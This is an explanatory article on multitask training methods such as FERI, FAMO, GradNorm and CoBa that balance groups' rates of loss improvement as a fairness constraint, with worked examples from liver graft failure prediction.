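# Equal rates of improvement as a fairness constraint in multitask training

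## Training one model for several groups

When one machine-learning model serves several groups of people, its errors can shrink faster for some groups than for others. In *FERI*, Li, Lai and colleagues (2023) trained a neural network on American liver transplant records to predict graft failure, meaning that the transplanted liver stops working. Their data covered about 142,000 adults and 16,449 children. They report that with standard training, the model improved quickly for children and slowly for adults.

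Fairness through Equitable Rate of Improvement (FERI) treats each group as a separate learning task and measures how fast the model's error falls on each. A group whose error falls faster than the others' gets less weight in the next round of training, so that all groups improve at about the same rate.

The idea is easier to state than to assess. Equal speed describes how a model improves during training, but most people who worry about a clinical model care about how often the trained model is wrong, and for whom. Relating the two requires some vocabulary from machine learning and the study of fairness.

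### Loss and gradient descent

A classifier of this kind outputs a probability, for instance a 0.8 chance that the graft will fail. Once the outcome is known, the loss measures how bad that output was. The usual loss is cross-entropy, the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual outcome. If the model gave failure a probability of 0.9 and the graft failed, the loss is 0.105. If it gave failure only 0.1, the loss is 2.303, so confident mistakes produce a large loss. An untrained two-way classifier gives each outcome a probability of about one half, so its loss curve tends to start near −ln(0.5) = 0.693.

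A model can reach a loss below that number without any medical insight. In Li and colleagues' data, 42.83% of the adults' grafts failed and 33.99% of the children's. A model that had learned only these two percentages would have a group loss (the average training loss over one group's examples) of 0.683 on adults and 0.641 on children.

A neural network contains a large number of adjustable values, its parameters, written together as θ. The gradient of the loss, ∇L, lists how steeply the loss would rise with a small increase in each parameter. Gradient descent moves every parameter a little way against its slope:

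θ_new = θ_old − α ∇L(θ_old)

The learning rate α sets the size of the step, and training repeats the step thousands of times.

With several groups there are several losses to bring down, and somebody has to decide how to combine them. The simplest answer is average-loss training, which minimises the plain average of the k group losses:

L_avg(θ) = (L₁(θ) + … + L_k(θ)) / k

This was Li and colleagues' baseline. The average is over groups, not patients. Children make up about a tenth of the records but half of the average, so each child's record counts roughly 8.6 times as much as an adult's. Oneto, Elders and colleagues (2018) chose the same kind of average on purpose in *Taking Advantage of Multitask Learning for Fair Classification*, as a first step towards not neglecting minorities.

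Averaging the losses also averages their gradients, which can stop one group from improving. In a toy model with two parameters, suppose the children's loss has gradient (3, 1) and the adults' loss has gradient (−1, 1). The average is (1, 1), and a step of size 0.01 against it lowers the children's loss by about 0.04 but leaves the adults' loss unchanged. If the children's gradient is instead weighted by one quarter and the adults' by three quarters, the combined gradient is (0, 1), and a step of the same size lowers both losses by about 0.01. The adults now improve, but the children improve only a quarter as much as before, and the total improvement is halved.

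In *FAMO*, Liu, Feng and colleagues (2023) describe the same problem for learning tasks in general. Following the average gradient can repeatedly produce little or even negative progress on some tasks. They call gradients conflicting when a step raises a task's loss, and also when a task improves but lags far behind the rest. Occasional conflict is common, and they don't consider it harmful in itself, but they want to prevent conflict that repeatedly holds back the same tasks.

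### Groups as tasks

Multitask learning means training one model to do several tasks. For example, a network might take a photograph of a room, estimate the distance to each surface, and label the objects. In the most common design, shared layers turn the input into an internal representation, and each task has its own small set of layers, called an output head, that turns this representation into an answer. The answer for task t on input x is f_t(g(x)), where g is the shared part and f_t is the head. Vandenhende, Georgoulis and colleagues (2020) call this hard parameter sharing in *Multi-Task Learning for Dense Prediction Tasks*. Each head learns only from its own task, but the shared layers receive a weighted sum of every task's gradient. Tasks therefore compete in the shared layers, where one with large gradients can outweigh another.

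Li and colleagues treat demographic groups as tasks. Their network passes 117 facts about the recipient and donor through shared layers, followed by separate heads for adults and children. For gender they used a male and a female head, and for race and ethnicity they used four heads (White, Black, Hispanic and Asian). The analogy with ordinary multitask learning is a little loose, because a photograph of a room has a correct answer for every task, whereas a patient is either an adult or a child, and all the heads make the same kind of prediction for different people.

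Oneto and colleagues argue that separate models for each group tend to overfit small groups because they have few examples, while a single shared model may mostly represent the largest group. They tested a compromise, group-specific classifiers trained jointly, on two datasets often used in fairness research, Adult (predicting income) and COMPAS (predicting reoffending). On these datasets, the jointly trained classifiers did better than both the independently trained classifiers and the shared classifier.

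Oneto and colleagues point out that using a separate head for each group requires knowing which group a person belongs to, and that some jurisdictions may not permit different classifiers for different groups. They therefore predicted the group from the other features and used the predicted group instead. In a liver clinic, separate heads for adults and children look fairly harmless because a patient's age is known and medically relevant, but separate heads by race would be much harder to defend.

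### Pareto-optimal models

When each group has its own loss, usually no single model is best for every group, because a change that helps adults may hurt children. To handle this, Sener and Koltun (2018), in *Multi-Task Learning as Multi-Objective Optimization*, used Pareto optimality, a concept from the theory of optimising several goals at once. One model dominates another if its loss is no higher on any task and lower on at least one. A model is Pareto-optimal if no other available model dominates it.

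Suppose that three models are available:

| Model | Adults' loss | Children's loss |
|---|---|---|
| P | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| Q | 0.58 | 0.50 |
| R | 0.60 | 0.60 |

P and Q are both Pareto-optimal, since moving from either one to the other helps one group and hurts the other. R is not Pareto-optimal, because P does just as well for adults and better for children. However, R is the only one of the three with equal losses for the two groups.

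In *Minimax Pareto Fairness*, Martinez, Bertran and Sapiro (2020) gave a synthetic example in which one group's data were noisier than the other's and no Pareto-optimal classifier had equal error for both groups. Closing the last part of the gap required making predictions worse for the better-off group without helping the other. They call this unnecessary harm and argue that a fair model should avoid it in fields such as healthcare.

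The model with the lowest average loss is always Pareto-optimal, because any model that dominated it would have a lower average loss. Objections to average-loss training must therefore be either that training fails to reach this model or that the model favours one group too much. Liu and colleagues provide limited evidence for the first objection. On an artificial problem with two tasks, they minimised the average loss from five starting points using Adam, a popular refinement of gradient descent, and one run never reached a Pareto-optimal solution. Because the problem was built to make this failure possible, the result shows that the failure can happen but not how often it does.

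### Measuring fairness and accuracy

Li and colleagues judged their model by two fairness gaps, both of which depend on yes-or-no predictions and not on the loss. To get such predictions, one picks a threshold and flags every patient whose predicted risk lies above it. Here are some invented results for 100 adults and 100 children:

| | Adults | Children |
|---|---|---|
| Grafts that failed | 40 | 30 |
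| Failed grafts that the model flagged | 28 (0.70) | 15 (0.50) |
| Surviving grafts that the model flagged | 12 of 60 (0.20) | 7 of 70 (0.10) |
| All patients flagged | 40 (0.40) | 22 (0.22) |

The demographic parity gap is the largest difference between groups in the share of positive predictions, in this case 0.40 − 0.22 = 0.18. It does not depend on the patients' actual outcomes. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, repeat two older objections to parity as a standard. A lender could satisfy it by accepting qualified applicants from one group and unqualified applicants from another, as long as it accepted the same percentage of each group. Parity also rules out a perfect predictor when the groups' true rates differ. The second objection applies to the transplant data. A model that predicted every outcome correctly would flag 42.83% of adults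 and 33.99% of children, a gap of about 0.088, so any model with a smaller gap must make some wrong predictions.

Hardt and colleagues proposed equalized odds as a better standard. It compares groups on the true positive rate (the share of actual failures that the model flags) and the false positive rate (the share of surviving grafts that it flags by mistake). Li and colleagues add the largest difference between groups in each rate, so the equalized odds gap in the table is 0.20 + 0.10 = 0.30. Fairlearn's *Common fairness metrics*, the guide to a widely used software library, uses the larger of the two differences, which would give 0.20. Gaps reported in different papers are comparable only if the papers follow the same convention.

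The main attraction of the equalized odds gap is that it is always zero for a perfect predictor. It and the parity gap both remain standard, and *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) uses both. The two can conflict when groups have different underlying rates, and *AI-driven healthcare*, a survey of the medical literature, suggests choosing between them by purpose. It leans towards equalized odds, or a related measure that compares only true positive rates, for diagnosing a disease, and finds parity more relevant for preventive programmes, which aim to reach every group. Predicting graft failure looks closer to diagnosis, so the equalized odds gap is probably the more informative of Li and colleagues' two measures.

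A fairness figure needs an accuracy figure beside it, because a model that flags nobody has no gap on either measure but is useless. The main accuracy figure in this literature is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Google's teaching page *Classification* explains it as the probability that the model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. For example, two failed grafts might have predicted risks of 0.8 and 0.4, and two surviving grafts 0.5 and 0.2. There are four ways to pair a failed graft with a surviving one, and the failed graft has the higher risk in three of them, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

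AUROC depends only on the ranking, so halving all four risks leaves it at 0.75, even though the loss changes and a threshold of 0.5 no longer flags anyone. Two groups can therefore have the same AUROC and quite different losses. This matters for FERI, which acts on the training losses and does not directly control rankings or flags.

### Where the idea came from

The goal of equal rates of improvement comes from multitask learning and originally had nothing to do with fairness. *GradNorm* (Chen, Badrinarayanan and colleagues, 2018; first posted in 2017) adjusted the weights of computer-vision tasks during training so that the tasks would learn at similar rates. FAMO (Fast Adaptive Multitask Optimization, 2023) was explicitly designed to equalize tasks' relative rates of improvement, without computing a separate gradient for each task. Later that year, Li and colleagues applied FAMO's update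 to demographic groups. Oneto and colleagues had already treated groups as tasks in 2018, but they sought fairness by constraining the model's predictions, not by controlling learning speeds. More recent medical work, *MultiFair* (Zubair, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), uses only part of the idea. It trains on several types of data at once, such as eye scans and clinical notes, while also trying to be fair across demographic groups. It balances the data types by how fast each one's AUROC is changing, but balances the groups by their current AUROC.

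## What counts as a rate of improvement

Suppose that during part of training, group A's loss falls from 1.00 to 0.90 and group B's falls from 0.50 to 0.45. A's loss has fallen twice as much in absolute terms, but both losses have fallen by 10%. If no model of this type could get B's loss below 0.40, then B has also achieved half of its possible reduction. Requiring the two groups to improve at equal rates therefore means choosing which comparison to use, and researchers have used at least five.

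### Five measures

Write L_t for a group's loss before the stretch and L_{t+1} for its loss afterwards. The simplest measure is the absolute fall in loss:

L_t − L_{t+1}

Its size depends on the units. If the task is to estimate distances and the loss is the squared error, changing from metres to centimetres multiplies every fall by 10,000. Dividing by the loss before the step removes the units and gives the relative rate of improvement:

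r_t = (L_t − L_{t+1}) / L_t

Liu and colleagues chose this rate for FAMO, and FERI inherits it. For small steps it equals the fall in the logarithm of the loss, because

ln L_t − ln L_{t+1} = −ln(1 − r_t) = r_t + r_t²/2 + …

and the squared term hardly matters when r_t is small. When the loss falls by 10%, its logarithm falls by 0.105. When the loss falls by 0.1%, its logarithm falls by 0.0010005.

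Cumulative progress compares the present loss with the loss at the start of training, L_0, so lower values mean more progress:

c_t = L_t / L_0

Each step multiplies this ratio by (1 − r_t), so two groups with the same relative rate at every step always have the same cumulative progress. But two groups with equal cumulative progress at a given step may be improving at different rates, since one may have made all its progress early on.

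The recent slope is a measure of current speed that uses validation loss, the loss on examples held out from training. Call it V_t. Divide it by its starting value V_0, and fit a straight line to the last N values by least squares:

V_j / V_0 ≈ s·j + b, for j = t − N + 1, …, t

The slope s is negative while the group is improving, and a steeper negative slope means faster improvement.

The last measure is the relative fall in excess loss. It counts only the part of the loss that training could still remove, the part above the loss floor L*:

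e_t = (L_t − L_{t+1}) / (L_t − L*)

To apply all five to groups A and B, suppose that A's loss started at 1.80 and B's at 0.60, that A's floor is 0 and B's is 0.40, and that the validation losses equal the training losses. The window has only two points, so the fitted slope is the change in the normalised loss.

| Measure | Group A | Group B | Group ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute fall in loss | 0.10 | 0.05 | A |
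| Relative rate | 10% | 10% | Neither |
| Cumulative progress | 0.50 | 0.75 | A |
| Slope of normalised validation loss | −0.056 | −0.083 | B |
| Relative fall in excess loss | 10% | 50% | B |

The choice of measure affects the weights, because methods of this kind shift weight towards whichever group is behind. In this example, B would gain weight under the absolute fall or cumulative progress, and A would gain weight under the slope or the excess loss. The weights would not change under the relative rate.

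### GradNorm

GradNorm is the best-known method built on one of these measures. Chen and colleagues describe it as balancing training rates, but they compare cumulative progress across tasks.

At each training step, GradNorm computes every task's loss ratio c_i, its present loss divided by its starting loss. It then divides each ratio by the average ratio c̄ across tasks:

q_i = c_i / c̄

Chen and colleagues call q_i the relative inverse training rate, "inverse" because a high value means the task is training slowly. Groups A and B have ratios of 0.50 and 0.75, which average 0.625, so q_i is 0.8 for A and 1.2 for B.

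The algorithm also measures how strongly each task pulls on the shared parameters. This is the length, or norm, of the task's weighted gradient, G_i = ‖w_i ∇L_i‖, where w_i is the task's weight. To save computing, Chen and colleagues usually take the gradient only for the last layer that all tasks share. In their main experiments this added about 5% to the training time. Each task then gets a target norm:

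target_i = Ḡ × q_i^p

Here Ḡ is the average gradient norm across tasks, and the exponent p sets how strongly the method pushes the tasks toward equal rates of improvement. When p = 0, every task has the same target norm, however much progress it has made. When p is positive, slow tasks have larger target norms than fast ones. If A and B both have norm 2, their targets are 1.6 and 2.4 at p = 1, and 1.43 and 2.63 at p = 1.5.

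Finally, GradNorm adds up the gaps between actual and target norms, Σ|G_i − target_i|, and adjusts the weights by gradient descent to shrink this sum. It holds the targets fixed because otherwise the weights could drift towards zero. It also rescales the weights to sum to the number of tasks, so that they don't change the overall learning rate. In the example at p = 1, one plain gradient step of size 0.025 moves A's weight from 1 to 0.95 and B's from 1 to 1.05.

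The right exponent depends on the tasks. Chen and colleagues used 0.12 for artificial tasks that were nearly alike and 1.5 for photographs of rooms, where the network had to estimate depth, label objects and work out which way each surface faced. On the photographs, GradNorm beat equal task weights on all three tasks. On a larger set of photographs, they trained 100 networks for 15,000 steps each, with fixed task weights chosen at random. None did as well as GradNorm after the same number of steps.

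It is hard to tell how much of this success comes from equalising progress. Nearly every exponent between 0 and 3 did better than equal weights, and Chen and colleagues concluded that any gradient balancing seems to help. In *Revisit the Imbalance Optimization in Multi-task Learning*, Guo, Yu and colleagues (2025) scaled each task's loss according to the norm of its gradient, which worked about as well as a computationally intensive search for the best fixed weights. Some of GradNorm's benefit may therefore come from putting gradients on a common scale, and the progress term may add less than the name "training rate" suggests.

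GradNorm is still in use. *PINNeval* (2026) describes it for networks trained to satisfy physical equations, with each equation as a task. GradNorm's record on newer problems is mixed. Vali Zadeh and Tomforde (2026), in *Adaptive Loss Balancing for Multi-Task Bioacoustic Classification*, trained models to recognise both species and call type in forest recordings. GradNorm was competitive on call type for some models, but it was consistently behind the other weighting methods on species and used more time and memory. None of the methods they compared was best throughout. Dynamic Weight Averaging, which gives more weight to tasks whose loss has recently fallen by a smaller proportion, was generally stronger on species when the whole network was trained.

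### CoBa

A loss ratio measures improvement since the start of training, so a task that improved a lot early and then stalled keeps its low ratio, and GradNorm still treats it as fast. In *CoBa*, Gong, Yu and colleagues (2024) used the recent slope of the validation loss instead. They were working on fine-tuning, in which an already trained language model is trained further on particular tasks. They wanted the tasks to finish learning together, because otherwise there may be no single stopping point that suits all of them.

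CoBa (Convergence Balancer) evaluates one small batch of validation examples at every step and fits the slope over a window of N steps. In the experiments, N was long enough to go through the validation set twice. The weights stay equal for the first pass, since early slopes are unreliable. After that, CoBa gives each of the K tasks a relative convergence score:

RCS_i = softmax_i(K·s_i / Σ_j |s_j|)

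The softmax function exponentiates each number and divides it by the sum of the exponentials, so the resulting scores are positive and sum to one. For A and B, inputs of −0.8 and −1.2 give scores of 0.60 and 0.40. CoBa would therefore favour A, whereas GradNorm shifted weight to B for the same two loss curves.

This score alone has a dangerous flaw. When a model starts to overfit a task, memorising its training examples and getting worse on new ones, the validation loss rises and the slope turns positive. That task then looks like the slowest of all and receives the most weight, which is likely to make the overfitting worse. Gong and colleagues therefore added an absolute convergence score, which compares a task's present slope with its own slopes over the last N steps:

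ACS_i = softmax_i(−N·s_i(t) / Σ_j |s_i(j)|)

A task scores high while it keeps improving steadily and low once its loss curve flattens or turns upwards. The final weight is D × RCS + (1 − D) × ACS. The divergence factor D stays at 1 while all tasks are improving steadily, and drops when the worst slope rises towards or above zero.

Gong and colleagues tested CoBa on code completion in five programming languages, using a model with 1.3 billion parameters. The score is the percentage of problems for which the model's first program passes all the tests. CoBa averaged 29.4, compared with 27.6 for equal weights and 27.4 for separate models. The gain over equal weights is 15 more problems solved out of 820 (164 per language). A model with 13 billion parameters gained more, from 49.5 to 52.9, or 28 problems.

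CoBa's results on other tasks vary. On question answering in several languages, its scores for Bengali and Telugu were 3 to 5 percentage points above those of separately trained models. These languages had only 426 training examples each, so this is perhaps the result most relevant to small groups of patients. On writing code from a description, CoBa scored 41.0 and equal weights scored 41.4. The abstract reports an improvement of up to 13% over the second-best method, which matches the test-writing task, where CoBa scored 17.7 and one rival scored 15.6. But equal weights scored 15.9 on that task, so the gain over the second-best method was about 11%.

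Another experiment, also on code completion with the smaller model, removed CoBa's components one at a time. Without the absolute score, the remaining part, which equalises slopes, averaged 28.1, only four problems better than equal weights. Without the relative score, the remaining part, which backs away from overfitting, averaged 28.7, nine problems better than equal weights. These differences are small and could partly be luck, but they give no reason to think that equal rates were the main source of CoBa's advantage.

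### Starting losses and small groups

Cumulative progress and the normalised slope both depend on the starting loss, which can vary by chance with the network's initial parameters. For classifiers, Chen and colleagues suggest replacing the starting loss where necessary with a theoretical value, the natural logarithm of the number of possible answers. In *Improvable Gap Balancing for Multi-Task Learning*, Dai, Fei and Lu (2023) divide by the average loss in the second pass through the data, reasoning that losses in the first pass may be too large to be representative.

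However, a theoretical start does not make groups comparable. In the liver transplant data, a model that learned only each group's failure rate would lower the loss by 1.5% for adults and 7.5% for children. By this measure, it would have made five times as much progress on children before learning anything that distinguishes one child from another. Relative rates give a similar result, since their accumulated effect is the same ratio.

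Fine-tuning creates the opposite problem. A task the model had already mostly learned starts with a low loss and little room to improve, so its ratio stays near 1 and the task looks slow.

Measured rates of improvement are noisier for small groups. Suppose individual patients' losses have a standard deviation of 0.6. An average over 100 patients then has a standard error of 0.06. The difference between averages over two separate sets of 100 has a standard error of 0.085, which is larger than B's entire fall of 0.05. A method that reacts to every step would therefore mostly respond to chance in the smaller group. With 10,000 patients in each set, the standard error of the difference would be 0.0085.

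Fitting a line makes the estimated rate much more precise. With 64 successive averages of 100 patients each, the slope would have a standard error of about 0.0004 per step if the errors are independent and the loss falls in a straight line. However, the estimate lags when a group stops improving, because a long window still includes the earlier period when the loss was falling steeply.

Recent systems use several such safeguards. *Is Text All You Need?* (2026), which trains a language model on speech, weights tasks by cumulative progress but uses a running average of each loss. It waits 1,000 steps before changing any weights and keeps them between 0.2 and 5. *Generative Representational Learning of Foundation Models for Recommendation* (2025) computes slopes much as CoBa does, over 64 steps and with 128 validation examples per task. Changing the loss weights directly had made training unstable,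 so the system changes how many training examples each task contributes. Without this scheduling, the average score fell from 0.703 to 0.679 on tasks that produce text, and from 0.775 to 0.762 on the rest.

### Training loss and validation loss

Measuring the training loss takes no extra computation, but the loss can fall because the model is memorising its training examples. This is more likely with small groups, which are easier to memorise. The training loss for a group of a few hundred patients might fall rapidly, leading the method to reduce that group's weight in training even though predictions for new patients from the group were not improving.

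In Chen and colleagues' experiments, training loss and error on new data sometimes diverged. On the larger set of room photographs, GradNorm cut the weight on depth estimation to less than a tenth of its starting value. The training loss for depth ended much higher than with equal weights, but the error on new photographs was about 5% lower.

Gong and colleagues compared the two losses more directly by adapting three earlier methods, including GradNorm and FAMO, to use validation loss. On code completion, the smaller model solved about four or five more problems out of 820 with each adapted version than with the original. The larger model's gains were also small. In *MFTCoder*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2023) had already proposed applying FAMO's relative rate to validation losses, but their reported experiments used a loss that balances tasks by their amount of data, so they provide little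 evidence about the proposal.

Measuring improvement by validation loss takes extra time. Compared with equal weights, CoBa took 22% to 26% longer per pass through the data, and the adapted versions of GradNorm and FAMO took nearly twice as long. Using validation loss also requires setting aside examples from every group, and small groups have the fewest to spare.

### Estimating the loss floor

Of the five measures, only the relative fall in excess loss accounts for how much improvement is still possible. The relative rate is the same formula with the floor set to zero. For cross-entropy, a floor of zero would mean some model of the chosen type could predict every outcome with certainty. Graft failure surely depends on things the transplant records do not capture, so zero is too low for both adults and children, and it may be further off for one group than the other.

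In one experiment in *Robust Multi-Task Learning with Excess Risks*, He, Zhou and colleagues (2024) trained a model to recognise two handwritten digits in each image, but randomised 80% of the training labels for one of the digits. The loss on that task stayed high because it could not fall much further. GradNorm and worst-group training both quickly moved most of the weight to the corrupted task, and performance on the clean task suffered. He and colleagues also tried a method that chooses weights using a clean validation set, but its performance still dropped sharply at high noise levels.

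Tasks can also stop improving even when their labels are good. Chen and colleagues' classifiers for glasses and head pose in photographs of faces soon gave the most common answer every time and got no better. The researchers acknowledge that GradNorm tends to keep increasing the weights of such tasks.

He and colleagues' remedy is to estimate the excess loss from the gradient. Near its lowest point a loss curve is roughly a bowl. With a single parameter θ and curvature h, this means

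L(θ) ≈ L* + ½h(θ − θ*)²

where θ* is the best value of the parameter. The gradient is g = h(θ − θ*), and substituting it into the first formula gives

L(θ) − L* ≈ g² / (2h)

The right-hand side does not depend on the floor. If the gradient is 1 and the curvature is 5, the excess loss is about 0.10, whether the floor is 0 or 0.40. With many parameters the curvature becomes a very large matrix, so He and colleagues approximate it from the accumulated squares of past gradients. This gives the excess loss only up to a constant factor, but they divide it by its initial value, which should remove the constant. In the digit experiment their estimates followed the true pattern closely, and their method put most of the weight on the clean task. The approximation is least reliable early in training, when the model may be far from any minimum.

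A more direct approach is to train a separate model for each group and use the loss it reaches as the floor. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2023) do this in *Efficient Stochastic Approximation of Minimax Excess Risk Optimization* to minimise the largest excess loss of any group. They prove that for convex problems, where any local minimum of the loss is also a global minimum, the error in the estimated floors shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, where T is the number of examples drawn from each group. Halving the error therefore takes four times as many examples. Training a neural network is not a convex problem, so the guarantee does not apply there.

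Dai and colleagues tried to avoid estimating floors, the lowest achievable loss on each task. The first version of their method assumes that every loss can reach zero, which they call inaccurate. In the second, a separate model learns by trial and error to choose the task weights, and its reward is the smallest normalised fall in loss on any task. FAMO could use floors if they were known, since Liu and colleagues' pseudocode suggests subtracting them from the task losses before training.

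The closer a group's loss is to its floor, the more a small error in the estimated floor changes its rate of improvement. Group B's fall from 0.50 to 0.45 removes 50% of its excess loss if the floor is 0.40, but 25% if the floor is 0.30 and 83% if it is 0.44. Small groups are likely to have the worst estimates. Their floors may well be overestimated, because a separate model trained on few patients tends to overfit, which raises its validation loss above the true floor. Where joint training beats separate training, as it did for Oneto and colleagues, the shared model's loss could fall below the estimated floor, leaving the group with a negative excess loss and no meaningful rate of improvement.

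## The update that maximises the slowest group's progress

A training method needs a measure of improvement and a rule for how closely the groups' rates must match. The method could require exactly equal rates, tolerate a limited gap, or make the lowest rate as high as possible. FAMO maximises the lowest rate, which often, but not always, makes the rates equal.

### Three forms of the constraint

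Let d be the update, so that one training step moves the parameters from θ to θ − αd, and let r_i be group i's relative rate of improvement in that step. The three forms are:

- Exact equality: r_i = r_j for every pair of groups
- Tolerance band: |r_i − r_j| ≤ ε for every pair of groups
- Max-min: choose d to make the smallest r_i as large as possible

Requiring exactly equal rates of improvement is not enough to determine an update. A step that changes nothing meets the requirement, and so does one that raises every group's loss by 1%. The constraint also needs a goal, such as making the common rate as high as possible.

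Even with that goal, requiring exactly equal rates can slow progress considerably. Take a model with two parameters and a learning rate of 0.01. For small steps, a group's relative rate is the learning rate times the dot product of d with the gradient of the group's log loss. Suppose this gradient is (1, 0) for adults and (2, 1) for children. Each row below maximises the lowest rate under its constraint, with the same penalty on long steps.

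| Constraint | Update d | Adults' rate | Children's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact equality | (0.50, −0.50) | 0.50% | 0.50% |
| Gap of at most 0.5 percentage points | (0.75, −0.25) | 0.75% | 1.25% |
| None (max-min) | (1, 0) | 1% | 2% |

The best step for adults helps children twice as much. Equalising the rates requires adding a component that hurts children, which uses up step length and so slows the adults too. Lengthening the equal-rate step to match the max-min step only raises both rates to 0.71%. If the children's gradient were (2, 0), every step would change their log loss by twice as much as the adults', so requiring exactly equal rates would prevent either group from improving.

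Katrutsa, Merkulov and colleagues (2020), in *Follow the bisector*, aimed for equal progress across tasks, but they measured each loss's fall relative to the length of its gradient rather than to the loss itself. Their update makes the same angle with every task's gradient. They tested it on 284,807 credit card transactions, 492 of them fraudulent, treating fraudulent and legitimate transactions as separate tasks. At the smallest learning rate, the method correctly classified 91.8% of fraudulent and 95.3% of legitimate transactions in the test set, compared with 89.5% and 98.4% for ordinary training. The test set held only about 98 frauds, so the method caught about two more frauds and raised roughly 1,800 more false alarms. It also took 150 passes through the data instead of 30.

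A tolerance band avoids some of these costs, but someone has to choose its width. Barthakur and Chamon (2025), in *Learning with Statistical Equality Constraints*, discuss such bands for constraints on a model's predictions, such as demographic parity. They warn that it is hard to foresee how a band will change the solution, and that a very narrow one can make the problem numerically unstable. Ramesh, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Task GRPO*, started with a band on the rewards that a language model earns on different reasoning tasks, then replaced it with a max-min problem that was easier to solve. With ε = 0, nearly all the weight went to whichever task had the lowest reward, so the other tasks got little training. They reduced this imbalance by also taking each task's latest improvement into account.

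A band can also be one-sided. The method in *Not All Objectives Are Born Equal* (Varam and AlHajri, 2026) follows the gradient of one primary objective as closely as possible while requiring a minimum amount of progress on every secondary objective. With several secondary objectives, there may be no update that meets all the minimums. The method also requires choosing a primary objective, which would be awkward if each objective represented a group of patients.

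The max-min form needs no tolerance or primary group. Among all updates of a given length, it picks the one with the highest minimum rate of improvement across groups.

### The max-min problem and its dual

FAMO's update starts from this problem:

max over d of min over i of { r_i / α − ½‖d‖² }

Here ‖d‖ is the length of d. For small steps, doubling d doubles every rate, so without the penalty ½‖d‖² there would be no best update. Doubling d quadruples the penalty, so the penalty eventually outweighs the gain.

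When the learning rate is small, the loss after the step is approximately L_i − α∇L_i·d. Substituting this into the definition of the relative rate gives

r_i / α ≈ (∇L_i · d) / L_i = g_i · d, where g_i = ∇ log L_i

The division by L_i turns the gradient of the loss into the gradient of its logarithm.

For a neural network, d may have millions of entries, so solving the problem directly would be slow. Liu and colleagues instead solve its dual, an equivalent problem with only one unknown per group. The smallest of several numbers is also their smallest possible weighted average, since no weighted average can be below the smallest number. The minimum over groups can therefore become a minimum over shares z_i, which are non-negative and sum to one:

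max over d of min over z of { (Σ z_i g_i) · d − ½‖d‖² }

The expression is concave in d and linear in z, so exchanging the maximum and the minimum leaves the answer unchanged. For any fixed shares, setting the derivative with respect to d to zero gives

d = Σ z_i g_i

Putting this back into the expression leaves

min over z of ½‖Σ z_i g_i‖²

The best update is therefore the shortest weighted average of the groups' log-loss gradients. With two groups, these averages form the line segment between the tips of the two gradients, and the update is the point on it nearest the origin. If the gradients are (1, 0) for adults and (0, 2) for children, that point is (0.8, 0.4), with shares of 0.8 for adults and 0.2 for children. Its dot product with each gradient is 0.8, so at a learning rate of 0.01 both groups improve by 0.8%.

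Using plain losses instead of log losses gives an older method, the multiple gradient descent algorithm (MGDA), which Sener and Koltun adapted to neural networks. They cite a proof that the shortest weighted average of the task gradients either improves every task or is zero. If it is zero, the model is Pareto-stationary, meaning that no small step improves every task at once. Every Pareto-optimal model is Pareto-stationary, but the converse is not always true.

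Researchers are still developing MGDA, and *Regularity-Aware Stochastic MGDA with Adaptive Per-Iterate Conflict-Avoidant Update* (2026) starts from the same max-min problem. MGDA balances absolute falls in loss, so a task whose loss is measured on a very small scale can hold back all the others. FAMO avoids this problem by balancing relative rates, which do not depend on units.

### When the rates are equal

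In the example with shares of 0.8 and 0.2, the two rates came out equal even though the problem did not require it. This always happens when every share is positive. To see why, take the best shares and move a tiny amount of share from group j to group i. The quantity being minimised, ½‖Σ z_i g_i‖², changes in proportion to

g_i · d − g_j · d

This is the difference between the two groups' rates, divided by α. If both shares are positive, share can be moved from either group to the other. If the difference were not zero, moving share in one of those directions would make the vector shorter, so the shares would not have been the best ones. The rates must therefore be equal.

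If group j's share is zero, share can only move into j. The vector is already the shortest average, so this move cannot shorten it, and j's rate must therefore be at least as high as that of any group with a positive share. In the table's example, the shortest average of (1, 0) and (2, 1) is (1, 0) itself, so children have a share of zero and still improve twice as fast as adults. The rates are unequal here because one group improves faster even with no share, and this does not slow the slowest group.

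Liu and colleagues prove the positive-share case with Lagrange multipliers. One term in the printed proof has the wrong sign, but it vanishes when all shares are positive, so the result stands. With the sign as printed, a group with zero share would improve more slowly than the rest, when it actually improves at least as fast.

Katrutsa and colleagues' theorem also guarantees equality only among tasks with non-zero weight. With two tasks, both weights are positive unless the gradients point in the same direction, because the shortest weighted average of two different vectors of equal length is their midpoint. With three or more tasks, some weights can be zero.

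### Rates from the change in loss

Finding the best shares exactly would require a separate gradient for each group at every step. FAMO avoids this with two approximations. First, it moves the current shares a little in the right direction at each step instead of solving for the best ones, and later steps continue the correction. Second, it estimates that direction without computing it from the gradients.

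The second shortcut works because of a convenient fact about the dual. The derivative of ½‖Σ z_i g_i‖² with respect to z_i is g_i · d, which is group i's rate divided by α. The rate can be estimated from the losses before and after the step:

Δ_i = log L_i(before) − log L_i(after) ≈ α g_i · d

So FAMO needs only each group's loss, computed twice. Share should move from groups with a large Δ_i to groups with a small one.

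Adjusting the shares directly could make some of them negative. FAMO therefore gives each group a logit ξ_i, an unrestricted number that starts at zero, and obtains the shares from the logits with the softmax function. The gradient for each logit, written out in *A GPU-Parallel Framework for Heterogeneous Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2026), is

δ_i = z_i (Δ_i − Σ_j z_j Δ_j)

It is negative for a group that improved by less than the weighted average. The logits then change by

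ξ_i(new) = ξ_i − β(δ_i + γξ_i)

where β is the logits' own learning rate and γ is the decay. A slow group's logit rises, and its share rises with it.

The full algorithm, which Li and colleagues later built on for FERI, repeats five operations:

1. Compute each group's loss L_i and its share z_i.
2. Calculate the group weights w_i = H z_i / L_i, where H = 1 / Σ(z_j / L_j).
3. Update the model with the weighted gradient Σ w_i ∇L_i.
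4. Compute the losses again on the same examples, using the updated model.
5. Update the logits.

The factor H renormalises the group weights so that they sum to one. Without it, the multiplier z_i / L_i would become very large as a loss approached zero, and training could become unstable. H changes the length of the update but not its direction, so it does not affect which group improves faster.

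Taking logarithms also requires positive losses. Cross-entropy meets this condition, but some losses used in reinforcement learning can be negative. *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026) applies FAMO to language model training by setting an artificial floor at a fixed margin below each objective's initial loss. The margin affects the measured rates. An initial fall of 0.01 counts as 10% if the margin is 0.1, but as 1% if the margin is 1.

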